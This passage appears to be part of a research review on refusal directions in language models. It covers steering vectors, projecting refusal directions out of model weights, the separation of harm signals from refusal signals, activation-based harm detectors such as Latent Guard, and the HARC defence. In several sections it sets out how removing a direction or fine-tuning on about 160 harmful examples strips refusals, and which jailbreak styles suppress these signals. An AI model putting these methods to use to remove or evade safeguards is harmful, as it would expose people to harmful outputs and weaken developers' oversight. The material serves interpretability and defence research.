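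Cheng and colleagues traced how each vector works by treating the model as a network of connections between its attention blocks and MLPs. They steered the model while holding most of the connections at their unsteered values, to see which ones the effect depends on. For the mean difference, about a tenth of the connections carried 85 per cent of the steering effect. The sets for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, and a set found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. A random set twice as large carried less than 10 per cent of the effect.

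Vectors with such low cosines can have the same effect partly because most of each vector is unimportant. Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the vectors shared some of the entries that mattered. A cosine depends on all the entries, so two vectors can look very different because of entries that the later layers hardly use.

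The models may have many directions that start a refusal but one main pathway that carries it out, so the word "single" is easier to defend as a description of the pathway. The evidence covers only vectors built to control refusal of harmful requests in models with two to eight billion parameters, and the comparison between vectors covers only two of those models. The evidence also can't be compared directly with the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because nobody has traced the pathways those directions act through.

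### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate mean difference for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks the model can't do, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person, for example by asking about its childhood. Another kind was mistaken refusals of benign prompts.

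In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The values ranged from −0.06, between incomplete questions and mistaken refusals, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Directions computed from different samples of prompts for the same kind of refusal usually had a similarity of 0.95 or more, so chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

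Two kinds of refusal can have directions with a cosine of 0.5 even if they have nothing in common except that they differ from harmless prompts. Ten of the 11 directions subtract an average taken from a common pool of harmless prompts, and that alone can produce such a cosine. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0, 0) for harmless prompts, (0, 1, 0) for incomplete questions and (0, 0, 1) for hate speech requests. Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. Evidence for a shared component of refusal therefore has to come mainly from interventions.

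Joad and colleagues steered three models along each direction and measured how often they refused prompts that deserved refusal and how often they refused benign ones (over-refusal). They made the test set difficult by filling half of it with prompts that the unsteered model handled wrongly. With strong steering, all 11 directions gave nearly the same result in Gemma, with refusal at 92 to 100 per cent and over-refusal at 93 to 100 per cent.

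This agreement means less than it seems to, because any two directions will look alike once the model refuses almost everything. At a moderate strength, over-refusal ranged from 38 per cent for several of the non-safety directions to 82 per cent for the professional-advice direction, while refusal stayed between 91 and 99 per cent. Much of that difference arises because some directions must be applied more strongly to have the same effect. The direction for help with crimes produced 98 per cent refusal and 66 per cent over-refusal, and the humanizing direction produced 100 and 66 per cent at twice the strength. The directions seem to give roughly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but at different strengths, which supports Joad and colleagues' conclusion. The one clear exception is the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which left refusal at 50 per cent and over-refusal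 at 47 per cent, about the same as in the unsteered model.

### Why removal gives a different answer

When Joad and colleagues projected out a direction derived from safety refusals, the models stopped refusing most requests in the safety categories. They summarise the remaining refusal rate in the four non-safety categories as roughly 0.3 to 0.5, although the individual figures run from 0.11 to 0.49 across the three models. The Gemma figures, 0.34 to 0.45, are the most informative because the researchers had picked the prompts from those that Gemma refused before the intervention, whereas Llama and Qwen could have started with lower refusal rates. Gemma kept more than a third of its refusals in each non-safety category, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than the removed direction.

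They also removed each of the 11 directions in turn and tested the effect on a pool of prompts from all the categories. In Gemma, removing any one of ten directions turned at most 4 per cent of refusals into answers, and removing the eleventh turned 14 per cent. When added, these directions made the same model refuse nearly everything, so they were sufficient for refusal but not necessary for it.

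This could mean that Gemma has many separate routes to refusal, but the formula for near misses offers a simpler explanation of at least part of it. Suppose v is a direction that the model uses, and w is a category's direction, with a cosine of 0.5 to v. Adding w with strength α raises the component along v by 0.5α, so doubling the strength has the same effect along v as adding v itself with strength α. Projecting out w leaves 75 per cent of the component along v, and a projection has no strength setting that could be increased to compensate. A direction that only partly overlaps with the one the model uses can therefore pass a steering test easily and fail a removal test.

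The paper reports that a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal did much better, removing 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 70 per cent in Llama and 81 per cent in Gemma. Its appendix doesn't quite support this. The Qwen figure came from a direction built from one dataset, and the other two came from the best of five attempts with a more selective mixture. The plain mixture removed only 35, 38 and 46 per cent on average. So one direction did remove most refusals in each model, as in the original experiments, but the researchers again found it by trying several.

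### Refusing from ignorance and refusing on principle

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal with better controls. A model might refuse to give a phone number because the person is fictional, or because the person is real and the number is private. The paper pairs each of these requests with a nearly identical one that the model could properly answer. It tests six models, three of which are retuned versions of the other three, on 213 such sets of four requests.

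The cosine between the two mean differences was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best. Each kind of refusal had its own control, so a shared baseline couldn't have raised this cosine. That makes it stronger evidence for a common component than the cosines among the 11 kinds. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between the two, but this follows from the cosine by arithmetic. A cosine of 0.75, for example, gives a component of √((1 + 0.75)/2), or about 0.94.

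They propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the last layer, the common direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separates legal and privacy terms from words about what is currently available. Part of the knowledge direction in the last layer is specific to that direction. They looked for this part in earlier layers and found almost none of it until near the end.

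The order of events is the weakest part of this account. Probes trained on one kind of refusal transferred unevenly to the other from the early layers onwards, so the model seems to represent some difference between the two long before the last layers. It may represent the reason early and only put it into its final form in the last layers. The steering results also vary by model. Adding either direction increased refusals of the control requests a lot in the retuned Llama, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma.

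### Directions that change how a model refuses

Different directions may produce the same decision but different explanations. Joad and colleagues saw this most clearly in Gemma. When they steered it along the humanizing direction, it cited its limits as an AI in all its refusals of a set of harmful requests. Steering it along any of several safety directions made it cite harm or ethics in every refusal. Llama most often refused on safety grounds when steered along the humanizing direction, so a direction's effect on the explanation depends on the model.

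Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. The directions that separated each kind from ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of 0.25.

They first tried to cause refusals on 50 benign questions by setting 250 sparse autoencoder features to the values typical of one kind of refusal. This is a broader intervention than adding a single direction. The harm features made the model refuse 8 of the 50 questions, and the self-reference features made it refuse 7. Random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. The numbers are small, but the two sets of features produced different styles of refusal. With the harm features active, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish and called language learning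 a "potentially dangerous endeavor". With the self-reference features active, it said it was a language model and couldn't learn anything personally.

Switching features off further separated the two kinds of refusal. With the harm features off, the model refused 55 per cent of harmful requests, down from 100, and still refused every question about itself. With the self-reference features off, it refused 35 per cent of questions about itself, down from 100, and 95 per cent of harmful requests. It dodged most of the questions about itself that it no longer formally refused, so it disclosed little more than before. Each figure comes from at most 20 prompts.

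In their main experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added one vector, the mean difference for harmful requests, to questions about the model itself. Gemma still refused more than 80 per cent of them, but its use of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with about 2 or fewer with random vectors. The reverse experiment, which added the self-reference vector to harmful requests, raised phrases like "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8. Khindkar and Povarova describe this asymmetry as roughly tenfold, but these figures put it at about threefold, and each experiment used ten prompts. A researcher who counted only refusals would have recorded no effect from the harmful-request vector, even though it changed how the refusals were worded.

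### Detectors that miss the control direction

A refusal probe's high accuracy, especially on its training examples, is not a reason to expect that its direction will control refusal if the selection step is skipped. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to tell politically sensitive questions from matched controls in nine models, and they reached 100 per cent accuracy at every layer tested. Probes for food versus technology did the same. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100 per cent at nearly every layer.

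This happens because Frank had 48 prompts and each activation had 4,096 numbers. When there are fewer examples than numbers, a linear classifier can nearly always find a direction that separates any two groups, even meaningless ones. The difference appeared on prompts left out of training, where accuracy was about 50 per cent with the shuffled labels and 73 to 100 per cent with the true labels.

Accuracy on new prompts is a better test of detection, but it still doesn't identify a control direction. In Son and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on knowledge-based refusals were 95 to 96 per cent accurate on that kind of refusal but only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety-based ones. Probes trained on safety-based refusals were 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge-based ones. Some of the gap might come from a badly placed threshold, since accuracy depends on the offset as well as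 the direction. But if every good detector found the same control direction, a probe this accurate on one kind of refusal should not perform so close to chance on the other.

Two detectors trained on the same refusals can also track different features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a trained probe with the mean difference in a small Qwen model, using cases where the model declined to answer because it lacked the information. The probe's direction mainly reflected the words that open a refusal, while the mean difference also reflected the question's topic and whether it concerned current events. At most one of these can be the refusal direction, and their detection scores don't show which.

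So not every detector finds the control direction. The Gemma results also support this, because removing each of those 11 vectors was nearly useless even though each was a mean difference and so detected better than chance.

### How far one direction reaches

The claim that one direction is enough to control refusal holds within limits, and language is one of them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared refusal directions for English and several less widely used languages. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, and adding or removing the English direction strongly affected responses to Belarusian requests. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer tested (cosine −0.01) and had almost no effect on responses to English requests. But the model's refusal signal for Bashkir was strongest in later layers,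 so part of the mismatch comes from comparing the languages at the same layer.

A single direction that controls refusal of harmful requests may also have little to do with how the same model evades a political question, such as one about Tiananmen. Frank found that the directions for politically sensitive questions and safety refusals were nearly perpendicular in models from three developers, with cosines of about 0.05, but closely aligned in the early layers of a fourth developer's model, with a cosine of 0.93. Removing the political direction changed how all four models in that experiment answered politically sensitive questions.

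In the open models they have tested, researchers can usually find one vector that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations and removes most refusals of harmful requests when projected out. They find it by testing how candidate vectors change the model's output. Other vectors also work, and a probe's accuracy isn't enough to identify any of these vectors.

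## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent one as harmless and still refuse it. The usual starting point for a refusal direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, which doesn't distinguish these two failures. Because a well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones, this difference mixes whether the model represents a request as harmful with whether it decides to refuse.

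Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when the model represents the request as harmful, and the second is 1 when the model is about to refuse. Refused harmful requests are at (1, 1) and answered harmless ones at (0, 0), so the difference between their means is (1, 1). A harmful request that the model answers, (1, 0), and a harmless one that it refuses, (0, 1), get the same score along that direction. A researcher needs these unusual cases to separate the two concepts. Subtracting answered harmful requests from refused harmful ones gives (0, 1), which tracks only refusal. Subtracting answered harmless requests from answered harmful ones gives (1, 0), which tracks only harm.

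### Where in the prompt each signal appears

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the unusual cases to look for two signals. Chat software adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the model's. Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. By either position, the model has processed the whole request, so the activations there could hold information about all of it.

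Zhao and colleagues clustered activations at two positions, the last instruction token and the last template token. At each position, one cluster came from harmful requests that the model refused and the other from harmless requests that it answered. At the instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the template token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the cluster centres at the instruction token, and the refusal direction is the difference at the template token. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

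A low cosine between the harm and refusal directions is weak evidence that they are separate, because the two directions come from different tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction from later in the prompt. The cosine was 0.977 when both directions were taken at the instruction token, where the examples used to build them overlap. The cosine also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late ones.

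There is also a problem with how requests were sorted into the clusters. Zhao and colleagues decided which requests counted as answered in the instruction-token analysis by running the models without the closing template, which makes them refuse less. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated that step on 18 models and found that the models mostly became incoherent instead of compliant. Counting these noncompliant replies as answers made the group of "accepted" harmful requests three to six times as large. If a model would normally refuse most of the requests in that group, we should expect them to resemble refused harmful requests.

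Mishra and colleagues' main test avoids this problem by comparing models with one another. For each pair of models, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the chance that model A's harm score is higher on a prompt that A refused than on one that A answered, and let π_B be the same for model B. They then computed

Π = π_A + π_B − 1.

If the two scores depend only on the request, a score that ranks A's refusals high must rank B's low. The two chances might then be 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a Π of 0. If each score instead follows its own model's decision, both chances might be 0.7, which gives a Π of 0.4. Across 78 pairs of models, the median Π was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. For comparison, the probability that a model assigns to opening its reply with a refusal, which is close to a direct measure of the decision, gave 0.45.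 Zhao and colleagues were therefore right about the two positions, although the cross-model test is better evidence for their claim than their clusters are.

One prompt in the study asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and its harm score flagged the prompt only at the instruction token, presumably because of the violent word. Gemma-3-12B refused, and its score flagged the prompt only at the template token.

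### The reply-inversion test

Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. The prompt states what a user wants and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

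| Prompt | Without steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | gives a recipe | refuses | refuses |
| Could making a cake cause harm? | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Could making a bomb cause harm? | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction produces a refusal in the first row and "Certainly" in the second. A vector that only made refusal words more likely couldn't do both, so this is good evidence that the direction affects how the model represents the request. Adding the refusal direction gives a negative answer in every row, including the last, where the correct answer is "Certainly", so it seems to make refusal words more likely whatever the question.

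The test leaves open what the refusal direction represents, although it gives clearer evidence about the harmfulness direction. When Zhao and colleagues posted about the work on LessWrong, a reader objected that a model that answers "No" to a question hasn't declined to answer it. They replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by triggering words the model learned to use when refusing. They also expected that, without the two fixed answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

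Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to Qwen2.5-14B and flipped 33 per cent of its answers, and a first attempt on Llama-3.1-8B flipped 23 per cent. But a second Llama experiment, which matched the size of the steering vectors and included random directions for comparison, flipped none, and the harm direction pushed the answers towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on the Qwen result alone.

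### Latent Guard

If a model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse, an operator could use that representation to catch harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard to do this. At each layer it compares the activation at the last instruction token with the average for harmful requests, μ₊, and the average for harmless ones, μ₋. Mishra and colleagues write the score as

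score = the average over all layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)],

and the detector flags a request when the score is zero or more. If h = (0, 1), μ₊ = (3, 4) and μ₋ = (4, 3) at some layer, the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so that layer contributes 0.2 towards flagging the request. The detector needs only about 100 examples of each class and no training beyond the averages.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Latent Guard did about as well or better across several kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. For example, on prompts that used persuasion against Qwen2, they report an accuracy of 75 per cent for Latent Guard and 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Every prompt in that comparison was harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have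 scored 100 per cent. The accuracies therefore partly reflect how readily each detector flags any prompt, harmful or not.

Mishra and colleagues controlled for this on 2,248 reworded prompts. Some were harmful requests in persuasive or innocent-sounding language, and others were harmless requests with alarming words. They used Llama Guard 3 as released and trained every other detector on the same 2,000 examples per class. They then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. The table gives medians over 15 models.

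| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe at the instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

With the original method of 100 examples per class, Latent Guard's median AUROC was 0.62, and Llama Guard 3 scored higher in every model, including on persuasion prompts. The choice of threshold can't explain that reversal, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The two studies used different models and prompts, but Mishra and colleagues tested more models and counted false alarms, so their comparison is the better guide to how Latent Guard would perform in practice.

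Activations at the instruction token do hold useful information. On persuasion prompts, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the sentence-embedding classifier, which uses only the text, and the probe was ahead in all 15 models. But it needed 2,000 examples per class to gain that lead, and over the whole set the two performed about equally. Much of what the models represent as harm at this position may be little more than what the wording shows.

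Moving Latent Guard to the template token raises the share of harmful requests it detects to 43.9 per cent, well above the share the model refuses. But at that position it mostly reflects the model's decision about whether to refuse. The extra detections come from near-refusals, such as replies that hedge or give a sanitised answer, and the detector tends to miss requests that the model answers fully. An operator who wants an independent check on refusal would have to use the weaker detector at the instruction token.

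### When refusal changes and the harm signal stays

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. According to the abstract of the conference version, this had "minimal impact" on the models' internal judgement of harm, so Latent Guard could still detect requests that the models no longer refused. According to the project page, the internal refusal signal also barely changed. If so, the models stopped refusing through some change that the refusal direction doesn't capture. The experiment shows that the harm signal can survive an attack on refusal, but because the fine-tuning targeted the replies, it doesn't show that the signal would survive an attack on the detector.

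A harmfulness signal could plausibly survive an intervention on refusal if the two directions are nearly orthogonal. If their cosine is 0.1, removing the refusal direction leaves 99 per cent of a component along the harmfulness direction. The activation at each token also depends only on that token and earlier ones, so an intervention confined to the template tokens after the instruction can't alter the activation at the last instruction token. Changes to the weights can alter it, because the model uses the same weights at every token.

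The harm signal also seems to persist when refusal fails in longer conversations, where an attacker spreads a harmful goal over several messages. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three models under three such attacks and found that harm became easier to read as the conversation went on. The harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a proxy for refusal. They conclude that the attacks don't work by suppressing the representation of harm. They didn't intervene on the activations, so this is evidence only that harm remained readable. They also suggest that a probe trained on single messages may do worse in long conversations, because the harmfulness direction shifts with the context and the kind of attack.

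### Removing refusal from four models

Reblitz-Richardson studied whether OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B can still make moral judgements after losing their refusal directions. Judging whether an act in a story is wrong is broader than recognising a harmful request, so the study is only indirect evidence about harm detectors.

Ai2 publishes versions of OLMo-3 from throughout its training, so researchers can see when the refusal direction appears. Reblitz-Richardson took the model before fine-tuning, computed the mean difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, and compared this with the refusal direction of the finished model. The cosine was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Random directions with a similar spread have a cosine above 0.070 only one time in 20, so the refusal direction has a weak precursor but mostly develops in later training.

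The paper contrasts this with a cosine of 0.999 for directions that represent moral content, but that figure comes from comparing stages within pretraining, the first round of training on general text. When the directions before and after fine-tuning are compared, the cosine for moral content is 0.757. The contrast with refusal is still large, and it fits the idea that the model learns to recognise moral content first and to refuse later.

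Reblitz-Richardson then removed the refusal direction from the weights and tested each model on 48 moral scenarios with fixed answer choices. In OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25 per cent of a set of borderline and harmful requests to none, while accuracy on the scenarios barely differed, at 0.73 against 0.75. With 48 scenarios, that is a difference of one answer. A comparison on a different set of harmful requests gave these results:

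| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Moral judgement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0.000 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

Llama is the exception, losing seven correct answers out of 48 and keeping about half of its refusals. Removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the fall. With the intervention at half strength, Llama had already lost four correct answers while its refusal rate was still 0.90. The sample is small, but the 95 per cent interval for the drop in accuracy at full strength, 6 to 25 percentage points, excludes zero.

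A likely reason is that Llama's refusals depend on much of the same information as its moral judgements. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests with opposite moral verdicts and copied part of the activation from one into the other. In Llama, copying only the directions that represent moral content produced 85 per cent of the effect that a full copy had on refusal, and 79 per cent of the effect it had on judgement. At the same layer of OLMo-3, the figures were 43 and 53 per cent. The main OLMo experiment used a later layer, with 42 pairs for refusal. Its figures were 24 and 66 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for a closely related difference included zero.

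The paper concludes that OLMo's refusals respond to harm and not to moral content in general. This goes somewhat beyond its results, because copying the single harm direction reproduced only about a third of the full effect on refusal, and what produces the rest remains unidentified.

Refusal and judgement are not completely independent in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson also projected directions out at one layer while the model ran, without changing the weights. Removing the direction for moral judgement raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction left judgement unchanged but raised refusals to 78, with 33 requests newly refused and 17 newly answered. Removing the same refusal direction from the weights had eliminated refusals. Researchers who claim that a direction controls refusal therefore need to specify how they removed it.

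In GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction tested removed refusal and kept the replies coherent. The best candidate, taken from the end of the prompt, turned 4 per cent of refusals on new requests into coherent answers, and a direction from the last token of the model's written reasoning turned none. Another, averaged over the whole reasoning, stopped 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. The harm direction in this model still separated harmful from harmless requests very clearly.

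The written reasoning may be part of the explanation. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a benign request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. Arguments that a refused request was harmless reversed six of ten refusals, and five of the same ten in a repeat. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that some of GPT-OSS's refusals depend on reasoning it writes after a probe on the prompt has taken its measurement.

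### Training harm and refusal to work together

If a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, a developer might try to make recognising harm lead more reliably to refusal. Chua and colleagues built HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to do this. They first measured how three kinds of jailbreak affect the harm and refusal directions. Persona prompts left the harm signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal instead, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. In the persona and rewording attacks, both signals were strong once the model had started writing its harmful reply, but that was too late to stop it.

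HARC therefore works on both the prompt and the reply. For a harmful prompt, let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the cosine between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. Training reduces the penalty

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is a target level. With m = 0.5, p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. For harmless prompts, the penalty falls when neither signal is active. Chua and colleagues apply the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, and add terms that teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

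The name "coupling" slightly overstates what the penalty does, because the penalty raises each signal separately and has no term linking them. Any link has to come from training both signals on the same prompts. A link does seem to form, since the cosine between the two directions rose clearly in the trained layers and in later layers.

Across four kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 43.0 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2 to 13.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Average scores on general ability tests hardly changed. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mistaken refusals fell from 10.9 to 3.5 per cent in Llama and from 9.1 to 2.6 per cent in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left attack success at 15.7 per cent in Llama and 25.7 per cent in Qwen, and raised mistaken refusals to 23.9 and 33.9 per cent respectively.

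That comparison doesn't show that coupling caused the whole difference, because the ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that keeps answers to harmless requests steady. An earlier defence called Circuit Breakers, which redirects a model's representations of harmful requests, came close to HARC on Llama, where 12.0 per cent of attacks succeeded, but on Qwen 50.9 per cent succeeded.

HARC was weakest against requests disguised as code, whose success rate fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 per cent in Llama and from 41.7 to 34.0 per cent in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts barely activate either direction, so the training has little to strengthen. They didn't test attackers who know how HARC works. They found that someone with access to the weights can undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

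Training the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together, as HARC does, may make refusals more reliable against ordinary jailbreaks, but it could also make a harm detector more vulnerable to changes in refusal. If training raised the cosine between the two directions from 0.1 to 0.9, projecting out the refusal direction would leave only 19 per cent of a component along the harmfulness direction, instead of 99 per cent.

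## What makes a detecting direction change behaviour

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that worked. That procedure doesn't explain why only some of the directions that detect a behaviour also change it. Researchers have made more progress on this question with other behaviours, such as how a model formats its output and whether it admits not knowing something.

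### One vector for output format

Galeone and colleagues studied two behaviours in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small chat model from Google. The first was output format. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, the model always put a code fence (a row of three backticks) above and below it.

Galeone and colleagues built a direction from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each token's vector with the final activation to get a score, called a logit, and computes next-token probabilities from these scores. Adding a token's vector to the activation therefore tends to make that token more likely. To get their direction, they took the vector for an opening brace, which begins plain JSON, and subtracted the vector for the code fence.

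The resulting direction distinguished fenced output from plain output. Adding the same direction in the late layers removed the fence on every test query, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

The vector worked in large part because it is the difference between the two tokens the model is choosing between, and because they added it close to the point where the model makes that choice. When they instead computed a direction from the activations, by comparing fenced with plain outputs, it was nearly perpendicular to that vector. So even for a behaviour this simple, a direction computed from activations can be very different from one known to control it.

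### Answers about places that don't exist

The second behaviour was inventing answers to questions like "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Norlandia doesn't exist, so Gemma should reply that it doesn't know of such a place. It made up an answer to about 70 per cent of such questions.

From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe and the mean difference both separated the model's activations on these questions from those on questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000. Some of this separation could come from the odd spelling of invented names, since the length of the name's embedding, before any layer has processed it, was enough for 83 per cent accuracy. But the output of one attention head also separated obscure real things from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests the model represents how familiar a name is as well as how it is spelled.

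Although the mean difference gave perfect detection, it did not give useful control, because adding it made the model invent *more* answers. Its cosine with the direction that Galeone and colleagues used to produce refusals was −0.06. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so these two were close to unrelated.

Galeone and colleagues use "refusal" to mean admitting ignorance or pointing out that something is fictional, in response to harmless requests. Son and colleagues found that refusals from ignorance and refusals on safety grounds have similar mean differences, but Galeone and colleagues didn't test whether their direction also controls safety refusals. They computed the direction by averaging the output vectors of a few words that typically open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracting the average for words such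 as "Yes" and "The", rather than deriving it from refusals themselves.

### What a cosine of 0.12 measures

The paper's best-known figure compares this control direction with a second detector, also built from hand-picked words. The second detector favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". It separated invented from real things almost perfectly, and its cosine similarity with the control direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

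The choice of words could produce most of the 0.12 cosine. The detector uses five words on each side and the control direction uses four. "I" has a positive weight in both and "The" has a negative weight in both, while "It" is positive in the detector and negative in the control direction. If all the word vectors had length one and were perpendicular to each other, "I" and "The" would each add 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 to the dot product and "It" would subtract 1/20, leaving 1/20. The two directions would have lengths of √(10/25) ≈ 0.63 and √(8/16) ≈ 0.71, so their cosine would be 0.05/(0.63 × 0.71), or about 0.11. Real word vectors aren't perpendicular, so this isn't a full explanation, but 0.12 could reflect the word lists more than any separation between knowing and acting inside the model.

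Overlapping lists would also explain why the cosine is so stable. Galeone and colleagues used the same words in four models from three families, with one to nine billion parameters, and the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20. In Gemma 2-2B it was 0.1197 before chat training and 0.1200 afterwards. They conclude that the gap between detection and control forms during pretraining. But both directions come from the output weights, so the Gemma result mainly shows that chat training hardly changed those weights. The mean difference is better evidence of a gap because it comes from the model's activations.

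The word-based detector could also steer the model. Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70 to about 40 per cent and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things.

### Turning the detector by 15 degrees

Galeone and colleagues then tried to combine detection and control in one vector. They rotated the word-based detector towards the control direction:

v(θ) = cos θ · v_detect + sin θ · v_perp,

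where v_perp is the part of the control direction perpendicular to the detector, rescaled to length one. At 15 degrees, the weights are 0.97 and 0.26, so the new vector is still mostly the detector.

Adding the rotated vector raised refusals from 40 to 73 per cent on 30 new questions with obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 per cent on 30 subtler questions, such as one about the signing of a fictional Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

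These figures compare the rotated vector with no steering, so they don't show that the rotation helped. An earlier trial compared angles using questions about 20 invented things. The model refused 60 per cent of the questions without steering, 85 per cent with the original detector, 90 per cent with the rotated one and 80 per cent with only v_perp, the perpendicular part of the control direction. The original and rotated detectors differed by one question, so the rotation may have added nothing. The original detector also steered about as well as v_perp in this trial.

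### Why the angle doesn't predict control

Galeone and colleagues rejected using the cosine between a detector and a control direction to judge whether the detector can steer, which would have let researchers check a probe without running the model. A detector computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to the control direction both for output format, which is easy to steer, and for invented answers, which are harder to steer. There is also more than one detecting direction to measure from. The two detectors for invented things were both nearly perfect, but the cosine between them was only 0.11.

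The cosine also doesn't predict what a model does without steering. The cosines are all small and similar, but when asked about things that don't exist, the models range from nearly always inventing an answer to never doing so. Llama 3.2-1B had the highest cosine of the four, 0.20, and refused every such question. Qwen 2.5-1.5B refused about 40 per cent, and Gemma usually made something up.

Galeone and colleagues instead propose testing whether the control direction also works as a detector. Its AUROC was close to 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented answers. The idea is reasonable, but two behaviours are too few to establish it, particularly since the researchers built the format vector from the tokens it was meant to control.

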